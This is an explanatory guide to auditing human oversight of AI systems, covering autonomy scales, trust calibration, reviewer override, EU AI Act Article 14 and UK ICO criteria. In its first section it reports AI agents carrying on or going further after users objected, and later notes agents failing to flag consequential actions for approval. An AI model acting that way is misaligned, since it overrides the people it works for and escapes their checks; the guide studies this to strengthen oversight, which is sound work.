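# Auditing human-AI coordination: does oversight fit the AI's autonomy, does trust fit its reliability, and can reviewers override it?

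## What the audit asks, and the ideas it rests on

An audit of human-AI coordination examines how people and an AI system share work, and whether the people can keep the system's mistakes from doing harm. Organisations that use AI for consequential work commonly assign someone to check what it produces, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require this for high-risk systems. This work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm is usually called human oversight. Having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so an auditor has to test for it. The audit covers one use case at a time, meaning one AI system doing one task in one workflow. A bank that uses the same language model to draft letters and to screen loan applications has two use cases, and may oversee one well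 and the other hardly at all.

The British Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends immigration actions to officials. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, lists it among the tools the immigration system is trying out or using. Its recommendations include deportations and conditions of immigration bail, according to training materials examined by the campaign group Privacy International. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. In a freedom of information case before the ICO, the British information regulator, the Home Office said that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages them to reject a recommendation if the action is not appropriate. But officials have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. Lawyers for people in immigration detention,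 in a statement published by Privacy International, complain that Home Office records lack detail and that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

If a file records that an official accepted a recommendation but gives no reasons, a later reader cannot tell whether the official read every page and agreed or clicked "accept" within seconds. Neither the material from Privacy International, a campaigner with a complaint to make, nor the Home Office's encouragement to reject recommendations proves whether officials review them properly.

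To interpret how often reviewers approve or correct an AI's outputs, an auditor needs to know which outputs were wrong. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company takes this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That may well be right, but if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a user who studied each one would also approve 97. Frequent corrections don't prove that oversight is good either, since reviewers may be correcting the wrong things, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out.

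### Three questions that do not average out

The audit examines whether the oversight of a use case fits how much the AI does by itself, and whether people rely on the AI as much as its measured reliability warrants. It also examines whether reviewers, the people assigned to check the AI's outputs or actions, can understand what they see, catch what is wrong and reverse it.

A high mark on one question cannot make up for a low mark on another, because someone stops a wrong output only if all three arrangements work on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI produces 100 wrong outputs. The workflow holds 90 of them for a person to review, and the other ten take effect at once. Reviewers look properly at 80% of those 90, or 72. If they can recognise and reverse only a quarter of the errors they look at, they stop 18. If they looked properly at all 90, they would stop 22 or 23, and about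 77 would still go through.

Real incidents show the same pattern. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures between people and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with software tools. Among 42 failed interventions in which the agent had relatively little autonomy, 25 were cases where the agent carried on, or went further, after the user had objected. The objection had reached the agent. These users had already noticed the problem, and what they lacked was control. (The incidents are all failures, so the figure cannot tell anyone how often objections work in general.)

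The ability to override an AI also doesn't help if reviewers miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with a coding agent on tasks that contained silent defects. One task was to add up a member's charges while treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. Participants had to notice that the agent had handled refunds wrongly, correct the logic and verify the new version. Across 71 attempts at such tasks, participants did not always complete all of these steps, even when they had revealing evidence in front of them.

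Sterz and colleagues give a philosophical account of effective oversight, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise and reduce the risk, has self-control (is not exhausted, for instance) and wants to do the job properly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is present but cannot in practice judge independently.

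### The terms

The working definition of oversight comes from a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it.

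Oversight is "deliberate" only if someone has assigned the work and trained the person for it, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake doesn't count. If several people share the work, each needs to know which part is theirs. When the group tried its framework on a hiring system, it found two formally appointed overseers and a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. Under the definition, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so signed review forms alone are not evidence of success.

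The examples below are all set in an imaginary hospital where an AI tool checks head CT scans for bleeding, a scenario adapted from Gaube and colleagues.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | How much the AI decides and does before a person must act, in practice and not only on paper | The tool reorders the waiting list by itself, but a doctor must act before treatment starts |
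| Human oversight | Assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may cause | A senior radiologist audits a sample of diagnoses every week |
| Reliability | How often the AI is right on a defined kind of case, measured independently of the reviewer's decision | The tool agrees with a separate expert panel on 94 of 100 adult scans |
| Trust | A person's belief or attitude about how well the AI will perform | A doctor expects the tool to miss almost nothing |
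| Reliance | What a person does with the output: follow it, change it or reject it | The doctor sends a patient home because the tool raised no flag |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | The doctor skips a region of the scan that she would normally examine |
| Override | A reviewer's decision to change, reject or stop an AI output or action | A radiologist strikes a false finding from the report |

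The audit has to measure reliability independently of the reviewers' decisions. If the hospital counted an output as correct whenever a radiologist accepted it, a radiologist who accepted everything would give the tool a perfect score.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because one can tell the difference. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. Accuracy alone doesn't show appropriate reliance, because a doctor who accepts every output of a tool that is right 94% of the time will also be right 94% of the time, without distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones.

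A reviewer's right to override the AI can also be merely formal. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, contrasts ceremonial sign-off with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Whether a reviewer overrides the AI depends partly on whether the institution will accept the consequences.

### Doing the task and overseeing it

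Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. In the hospital, the task layer contains the AI tool and the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it to reach a diagnosis. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The oversight layer contains the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses, the clinical safety officers who watch for a decline in the tool's performance, and the software that records diagnoses for them.

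The layers describe roles, and one person can hold both. A radiologist who uses the tool on a patient's scan is doing the task. When she overrides a wrong output and reports that the tool keeps making the same mistake, she is overseeing it. AI agents make this double role routine, because the person who wants the job finished is also the one the agent asks for permission. Mitchell and colleagues stress that this is demanding, because the user pursues her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. An auditor should therefore ask what time and instructions a person has for oversight, separate from those for the task.

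Overseeing a task is different work from doing it. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to collect design ideas and did not measure how many errors people caught, but they show that a competent person told to "check the AI" can be left with no workable way to do it.

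Oversight also differs in scope and purpose. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks at many cases over days or weeks and changes the system or the work around it, as when a developer sees accuracy falling and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order retraining based on patients' reports. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance monitoring as happening in real time too, so its purpose distinguishes it better than its speed.

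The distances matter because some faults are invisible from close up. If the tool misses bleeds more often in one group of patients than in another, a radiologist who sees one scan at a time may never notice, however careful she is. A safety officer with the month's figures could notice, but too late to help the patients those figures cover. A reviewer who finds a fault she can't fix needs a way to pass it on to someone who can.

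### What oversight can aim at

Gaube and colleagues order the aims of oversight by how much they demand. Handover means a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so she must know what is going on at that moment. Error detection means finding inadequate outputs among the adequate ones and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means the person and the AI do better together than either would alone, which requires the reviewer to also leave correct outputs in place.

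Synergy, where a human and an AI together do better than either alone, is much harder to reach than error detection. If an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer corrects six of the ten errors but wrongly overrides nine of the correct outputs, the pair gets 87 right, three fewer than the AI alone. Results like this seem to be common. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

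That finding is a reason to doubt any claim of synergy that hasn't been measured. Review can still be worthwhile, because some errors do more harm than others. If the six corrected errors were missed bleeds and the nine false overrides led only to second scans, the hospital would be right to keep the reviewer. The organisation should say in advance which aim it claims for review, because evidence that reviewers catch errors doesn't show that they improve the overall result.

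### Where the ideas come from

Most of these ideas come from research on older machines. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. She also needs more skill than usual when she takes over, because something has already gone wrong. And she lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get. On this account, handover is difficult, even though it may be the least demanding aim of oversight.

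Having the operator monitor the computer does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (A reviewer can likewise tick a "reviewed" box without taking in the material.) Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the plant installed the computer because it decides better than the operator. The operator then cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

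The half-hour limit concerns watching for rare events, which is not quite what a reviewer with a steady queue of AI-written documents does. The argument about checking a better decision-maker applies more directly to AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that to find an error in an analysis by general-purpose AI, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or derive it independently, in which case the AI has saved no work. This is not always true, because checking sometimes takes far less work than doing. For example, a reviewer can look up whether a cited court case exists without writing the brief. But the claim holds where no such shortcut exists, and in those cases an organisation cannot have both the full saving of time and a real check.

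Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) describes three problems in how people use automation: misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Designers of alarms often overlook how rarely faults occur. Suppose one check in 1,000 has a fault, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 2% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, it will sound 99 times for real faults and 1,998 times for nothing. Operators who learn to ignore it do so because most of the alarms they hear are false. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance, so the operator's job becomes whatever is left over. An auditor who finds over-reliance should consider how the job was designed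 before blaming the reviewers.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator who trusts a machine may still not use it if she lacks the time to engage it. Auditors therefore cannot use a trust questionnaire in place of a record of what people did, or learn from that record alone why they did it.

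Lee and See argue that trust in automation should match its capability, which they call calibration. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also call for resolution, which means that trust rises and falls as capability does. Imagine a tool that reads typed invoices with 99% accuracy and handwritten ones with 71%, in equal numbers. A clerk who expects 85% accuracy on both is right on average, but she will waste effort checking the typed invoices and let too many mistakes through on the handwritten ones. An auditor who compared only the averages would miss this problem.

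## Choosing the criteria and the evidence

An auditor should decide what would count as a pass before looking at how a use case works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that almost any arrangement can count as compliant where no concrete standard exists. An organisation can then defend whatever it did, in hindsight, as the best option available. This is harder if the auditor and the organisation agreed the criteria in writing beforehand.

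Criteria can come from law, regulators' guidance or the organisation's own promises. A company that tells customers that a person checks every letter has set itself a criterion, even if no law requires the check.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system must achieve. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, and most of it is directly relevant to the audit's questions.

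| Provision | What it requires | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 14(3) | Oversight measures commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use | Does oversight fit the AI's autonomy? |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally | Does reliance fit reliability? Can reviewers catch errors? |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs | Does reliance fit reliability? |
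| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret outputs correctly | Can reviewers understand what they see? |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse an output | Can reviewers reverse errors? |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Can reviewers stop the AI? |

Point (b) requires less than the audit does. A reviewer can know that people over-rely on machines and still do it herself at the end of a long shift. Article 14 also names only over-reliance, so a team that rejects a third of the AI's correct outputs out of distrust would not violate point (b). An auditor who wants to test for under-reliance needs another source for that criterion, such as the organisation's own targets for accuracy or delay.

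The Act gives no numbers either, so the auditor has to turn its phrases into criteria that a use case can pass or fail. The Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) has a non-binding guide to Article 14 that describes an imaginary system that proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official must validate each amount. For that system, point (d) might become: "An official can change any proposed amount before the family is told, without asking a manager, and in a test at least nine officials in ten do so correctly." The organisation should justify its choice of nine in ten by the harm that a wrong amount does to a family.

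Article 14 mostly concerns how the provider, the company that develops the system, designs and supplies it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. But a hospital or bank could buy a system with an excellent override function and give its reviewers no time to use it. Article 26 addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use and keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months. Most audits examine a deployer, so they need Article 14 for what reviewers should be able to do and Article 26 for the deployer's duty to find and support suitable people.

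Neither duty applies yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. An audit in 2026 can use Article 14 as a criterion, but its findings will be about readiness to comply, not breach.

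An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions with significant effects that a machine makes alone, so whether a company broke the law can depend on whether a human really reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million under the GDPR for making unlawful automated decisions and telling drivers too little (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal.

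### What makes human involvement meaningful

British law now makes the same question explicit. A decision is "solely automated" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out five criteria for telling when involvement is meaningful. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
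- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO calls the list non-exhaustive and wants people to apply it to every decision about a person. It rejects ad hoc spot checks because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. Organisations should record what the reviewer did.

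This objection applies to spot checks that replace review. An auditor may still sample decisions to measure how well reviewers work, since nobody then relies on the sample to protect the people whose files were not sampled.

The criteria leave much to the auditor's judgment. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but an auditor would want to know what the manager looked at and whether she would have noticed if the clock had been wrong.

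Failing the British test has a different consequence from failing Article 14. New British rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). They give organisations more freedom to let a machine make significant decisions alone, provided that safeguards are in place. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, describes this as a move away from prohibition. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. If an auditor finds that a lender's human review is not meaningful, the lender has been making automated decisions without knowing it, and has probably not given applicants the safeguards that go with them. But the finding does not by itself make the lender's decisions unlawful.

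The five criteria may still change, so an auditor who uses them now should record the date of the draft. The ICO's *Technology* page of planned guidance lists the final version for winter 2026, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the regulator still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also coming. It will draw on a call for evidence about AI agents that closed on 20 November, which Rijo (2026) describes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

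California's test for human involvement, set out in privacy regulations adopted in 2025, is shorter. It requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, who analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and who has the authority to make or change the decision. If a business uses the output to make a significant decision without such a person, the rules on automated decision-making apply, and the business must comply with them from 1 January 2027. One set of audit questions can serve both the Californian and British tests, because both require the reviewer to have knowledge and authority and to consider the material behind the output as well as the output itself.

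### The regulator's toolkit and the unfinished standards

The ICO also publishes audit toolkits, and the ICO's *Human review* turns the general idea into things an auditor can ask to see. It expects organisations to have:

- a written test plan for the AI's accuracy, with a sampling method, a sample size, a target and a tolerance;
- a log of overrides with the reasons for them;
- reviewers with suitable qualifications, adequate training and a manageable caseload;
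- reporting lines that make reviewers independent and let them influence senior decisions;
- a way to review decisions again if one reviewer turns out to have gone wrong.

Among the optional extras it lists "mystery shopping", in which the organisation feeds reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

A log that contains only overrides would repeat the weakness of the Home Office's immigration tool, where officials explain their decision only when they reject the tool's recommendation. Nobody could calculate an override rate from such a log, because it would omit the accepted cases. A separate part of the toolkit does ask organisations to log review decisions in general, with the considerations behind them. AESIA says the system should record both what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. With that record for every case, an auditor can at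 least see what reviewers changed.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Once the EU has recognised a standard for part of the AI Act, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet that part. The European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. Langer and colleagues described ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight, as a committee draft in 2025. Drafts can change a good deal before publication, so an auditor using either should check its current status and cite the exact version.

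### Describing the oversight before judging it

Before applying any criterion, the auditor needs an agreed description of who does what. Gaube and colleagues offer a template that separates doing a task from overseeing it. For the task, the organisation describes its goals and risks, the AI system (including its autonomy and known failures), the people who work with it, and the rules they work under. For oversight, it describes the purpose, the tools, the people and their authority, the organisation around them, and how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. The organisation completes the oversight parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, so that a gap in any of them is easy to see.

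Gaube and colleagues also list conditions that monitoring and intervention depend on, and these make good audit questions:

- **Availability:** does the relevant information reach the overseer in time?
- **Detection:** can she notice it among everything else on the screen?
- **Interpretation:** does she draw the right conclusion from it?
- **Capability:** does she have the authority, skill and willingness to act?
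- **Feasibility:** is there an action she can take now that would deal with the risk, at a bearable cost?

Suppose the aid system proposes too little for a family because it used last year's income. If the current payslip is in another database the official cannot open, this is an availability failure, and training her to be more sceptical will not help. If the payslip is on the fourth tab of her screen, this is probably a detection failure, and a better layout might help.

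The group tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that good answers needed experts in the work, the technology and governance. But a completed template is the organisation's own account. Although it can reveal that nobody has the authority to stop a system, it cannot show that someone with that authority would use it in time.

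### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe compliance testing as ranging from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist turns Article 14 into items for an auditor to tick. Their examples include whether someone has told the overseer about over-reliance, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the AI for a set time while researchers record whether they notice its errors, intervene when they should, and choose the right outputs to override.

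Checklists are cheap and quick, and two auditors will usually tick the same boxes. They also catch plain omissions, such as a missing stop button, without an experiment. But an organisation can satisfy every item in the example without a reviewer ever stopping an error. Adding items doesn't solve this, because there is always another requirement one could specify, such as the overseer's skills, the longest permissible shift or the size of the warning text.

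AESIA's guide shows how easily an organisation could mistake documentation for proof that its reviewers are effective. The guide recommends a "forced error" mode, for use only in test environments, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes so that the deployer can analyse how people respond. But its list of 32 suggested documents consists of requirements, manuals and governance papers. For forced errors, it includes the manual that describes the function but no record of how many errors people caught. The list is meant to support technical documentation, so collecting all 32 documents would not prove that reviewers are effective.

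Empirical tests directly measure whether oversight works, but they can be difficult to run and interpret. Langer and colleagues note that the tests require people trained in experimental methods, such as psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. A result from one setting may not hold in another, and it is unclear whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Reaching a general conclusion, such as which kind of explanation helps overseers most, often takes several studies. Some requirements also lack an agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so two experts may disagree about whether an overseer missed an unfair output.

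These drawbacks matter less for an audit than for research. An auditor only has to find out whether these reviewers, with this queue and this screen, catch the errors that matter, not which explanations work best for people in general. A small test can sometimes settle that. Suppose reviewers see five wrong outputs and have the same independent chance of catching each one. If the true detection rate were 90%, they would catch one or none in only about 1 in 2,000 such tests, so a result that poor is strong evidence of a problem. A perfect result is much weaker evidence that review works. A team that catches only 80% of errors would catch all five in about a third of tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a team that catches 60% would do so in about 8%. An auditor therefore needs many more cases to confirm that review works than to show that it doesn't.

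Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. That rule would miss the worst cases, where the checklist shows no problems but the review still doesn't work. It seems better to choose the methods according to the possible harm. For an AI that drafts internal meeting notes, completing a checklist and reading some records may be enough. If the AI proposes to refuse people housing or medical treatment, the organisation should test its reviewers even when the checklist and records show no problems.

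### A ladder of evidence

Several other kinds of evidence fall between a written policy and a controlled test. The table orders them by how directly they relate to whether people stop wrong outputs, with the official who checks proposed amounts of aid as the example.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Officials have the duty to check amounts and the authority to change them | Whether anyone follows the policy |
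| Training record | An official attended the course and passed its quiz | Whether she can apply it to a real file |
| Log | What the AI proposed, what she decided, and when | Whether the amounts she accepted were right |
| Interview | Why she accepts or changes amounts, and what gets in her way | How often this happens, since people forget and protect themselves |
| Observed work | Which documents she opens and how she uses the screen | How she works unobserved, and what she does with rare errors |
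| Controlled test | How many known errors she catches under set conditions | Whether she does as well under her normal workload |

Auditors still need lower-ranked evidence when they have higher-ranked evidence. An official might correct every error in a test but lack the authority to change an amount in a real case, and auditors would learn this only from the policy and her manager's conduct. Logs are also useful alongside observation because they can cover a year of decisions, while an observer sees perhaps a day of them.

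Disagreements between the sources are often the most useful finding. For example, a policy may allow ten minutes for each file while the log shows an official closing 40 files in an hour, an average of 90 seconds each. She may be careless, or the files may be simple. An auditor might also learn from an interview that her team has a daily target, in which case whoever set the target is responsible for fixing the problem.

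Managers' reports about their own oversight should rank low as evidence. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey did not measure whether the checks found anything. Its figures are also hard to reconcile with the ICO's finding, reported in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions.

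An audit report should name the strongest evidence behind each conclusion. A board learns more from "The policy gives officials authority to change amounts, but nobody has tested whether they notice wrong ones" than from a green mark beside "human oversight".

### Who should audit, and with what access

The auditor should not be the person who designed the review, manages the reviewers or sold the system, since each has a reason to find that the oversight works. Internal auditors can do the job if they report to someone outside the department that uses the AI. They know the organisation and can repeat the audit often. Outside auditors have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, but their access depends on their contract. Where the AI could do serious harm, an organisation could have its own auditors do the routine work and bring in an outsider to check their method and repeat part of the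 test.

One person will rarely have all the skills an audit needs. Someone has to know the work well enough to say which outputs were wrong, someone has to extract the logs and understand what the system recorded, and a test needs someone who knows how to run studies with people. In a small organisation, these may be an experienced caseworker from another team, a member of the IT staff and a consultant hired for a few days.

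The auditors need the full record of reviewed cases, including those reviewers accepted, with times and each output as it appeared on the reviewer's screen. An export made afterwards may not show that reviewers had to scroll down to see a warning. The auditors also need later outcomes, such as appeals and complaints, and a test environment that behaves like the real one. They should be able to talk to reviewers without a manager in the room. Reviewers will speak more freely if the organisation has promised not to use the audit to discipline them.

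Much of this has to be arranged before the audit begins. If a deployer keeps logs only for the six-month minimum in Article 26, half the year's logs will be missing at an annual audit. The vendor may hold some of the records, and will have to hand them over only if the contract requires it. If an organisation withholds requested evidence, the auditors should list the request and the refusal, and mark every conclusion that depended on that evidence as unverified.

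## Finding each use case's autonomy level and checking that oversight matches it

An organisation may say that it keeps a "human in the loop" or that its AI only offers "decision support". Neither phrase tells an auditor how much the AI does before a person has to act. Finding that out, and judging whether the oversight fits, takes five steps:

1. List the use cases.
2. Record the autonomy level that the organisation declares for each one.
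3. Establish the real level from settings, logs and observation.
4. Work out how much oversight the possible harm calls for.
5. Compare that with the oversight people actually carry out.

As with any other criterion, the auditor and the organisation should agree the rule for step 4 before anyone opens the logs.

### The list and the declared levels

The IT department's contracts won't list every use case, because vendors add AI features to software the organisation already has, and staff use chatbots the organisation didn't provide. The auditor should also ask each team what AI it uses, and check expense claims and the list of programs with access to the organisation's data.

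The entry for each use case should give the task, the people it affects, the number of outputs a day and the person responsible for oversight. It should also list everything the AI has permission to do, such as sending messages, paying invoices or deleting records. If an assistant that drafts replies to customers also has permission to send them, changing a single setting may be enough to let it send them by itself.

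To establish the declared level, the auditor copies the organisation's words, with their source and date, and then matches them to a level on a scale. The auditor often has to ask what the words mean, since "human in the loop" could describe a doctor who makes her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, or a clerk who has 30 seconds to veto a payment. If a privacy notice states that a person reviews every application but the vendor's manual describes automatic rejection below a score of 40, the auditor should record both statements and report the contradiction as a finding.

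### Scales of autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978, while studying how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. In the simplified form that later researchers use, it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
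6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells her only if she asks.
9. It acts, and tells her only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to her.

For an auditor, the most important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The two levels can look almost identical on screen, and the difference may come down to a timeout setting. The auditor can tell them apart by leaving a request unanswered in a test environment.

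The scale gives one number for a whole system, which can mislead. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out in 2000 that a machine can take over four functions, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For example, a hiring tool might collect candidates' answers, score them, recommend whom to reject, and email the rejected candidates once a manager approves. If the manager sees only the score, the tool has acquired and analysed the information alone, and she has little basis for disagreeing with it, even though the organisation may call the tool advisory because she makes the decision. An auditor who records a level for each function will notice this and know to ask whether she can open the answers.

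### What reviewers do at each level

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the person using the agent, whereas older scales describe the machine. These roles suit an audit because an auditor can look for traces of what a person did. The table adds the evidence that would show each role.

| Role | What the reviewer does | Evidence that would show it |
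|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the AI for help | The AI acts only after a person's request |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Shares the planning and the tasks, edits the AI's work and can take over any part | An edit history with her changes, and cases where she took over |
| Consultant (level 3) | Gives feedback and direction; can pause the AI and request changes, but may have no way to edit or take over | Messages with specific feedback, and revisions that follow from it |
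| Approver (level 4) | Responds only when the AI is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action | The list of actions that trigger a request, and what she opened before answering |
| Observer (level 5) | Reads activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch | Records of who read the logs and when, and a successful test of the switch |

An organisation can claim one role for its staff while its software supports only another. If staff are supposed to correct the AI's work under the policy but can only type comments, they are consultants at most. If they can only read logs and switch the agent off, they aren't approving its actions.

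Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an auditor has to check that the approver is a person. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes two settings for Anthropic's programming agent. In one, the agent asks the user before every file change and command. In the other, which Anthropic has since made the default, an automatic classifier checks each action for signs of danger. The classifier may well be the better safeguard, but an organisation that switches to it can't count its checks as human oversight.

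The approver's role raises the most doubts. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep a disengaged user from rubber-stamping requests, and how an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. If an agent fails to flag a consequential action, the reviewer never sees a request. The auditor should compare the approval records with the full log of actions and look for risky ones that took effect without a request.

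### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult someone before each step. They propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment would require renewal.

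Their proposed test, the "assisted evaluation", first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a target success rate, a person gives it the approvals and rejections typical of level 4, then the feedback typical of level 3, and so on until it passes. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks alone, 78% with approvals and 96% with feedback on its plans. With a target of 95%, it would count as a level 3 agent.

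The evaluation measures how much involvement an agent needs, which may differ from how much it gets. If a company runs that same agent with approvals only, the auditor has reason to expect it to fail at about one task in five. A certificate couldn't rule out this mismatch, because it would describe how the agent behaves and not how carefully people respond to it. For example, Feng and colleagues say that an agent that can earn money after a simple approval from its user carries similar risks to one that can earn money by itself.

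### Levels or continua

Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, argues that fixed categories such as "human in the loop" don't capture how one system plays different roles in different settings, or how its role shifts as developers update it. HAIG replaces them with three continuous dimensions: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how far the work runs without people), and accountability configuration (who answers for the result). Each dimension has thresholds at which a different kind of governance is needed.

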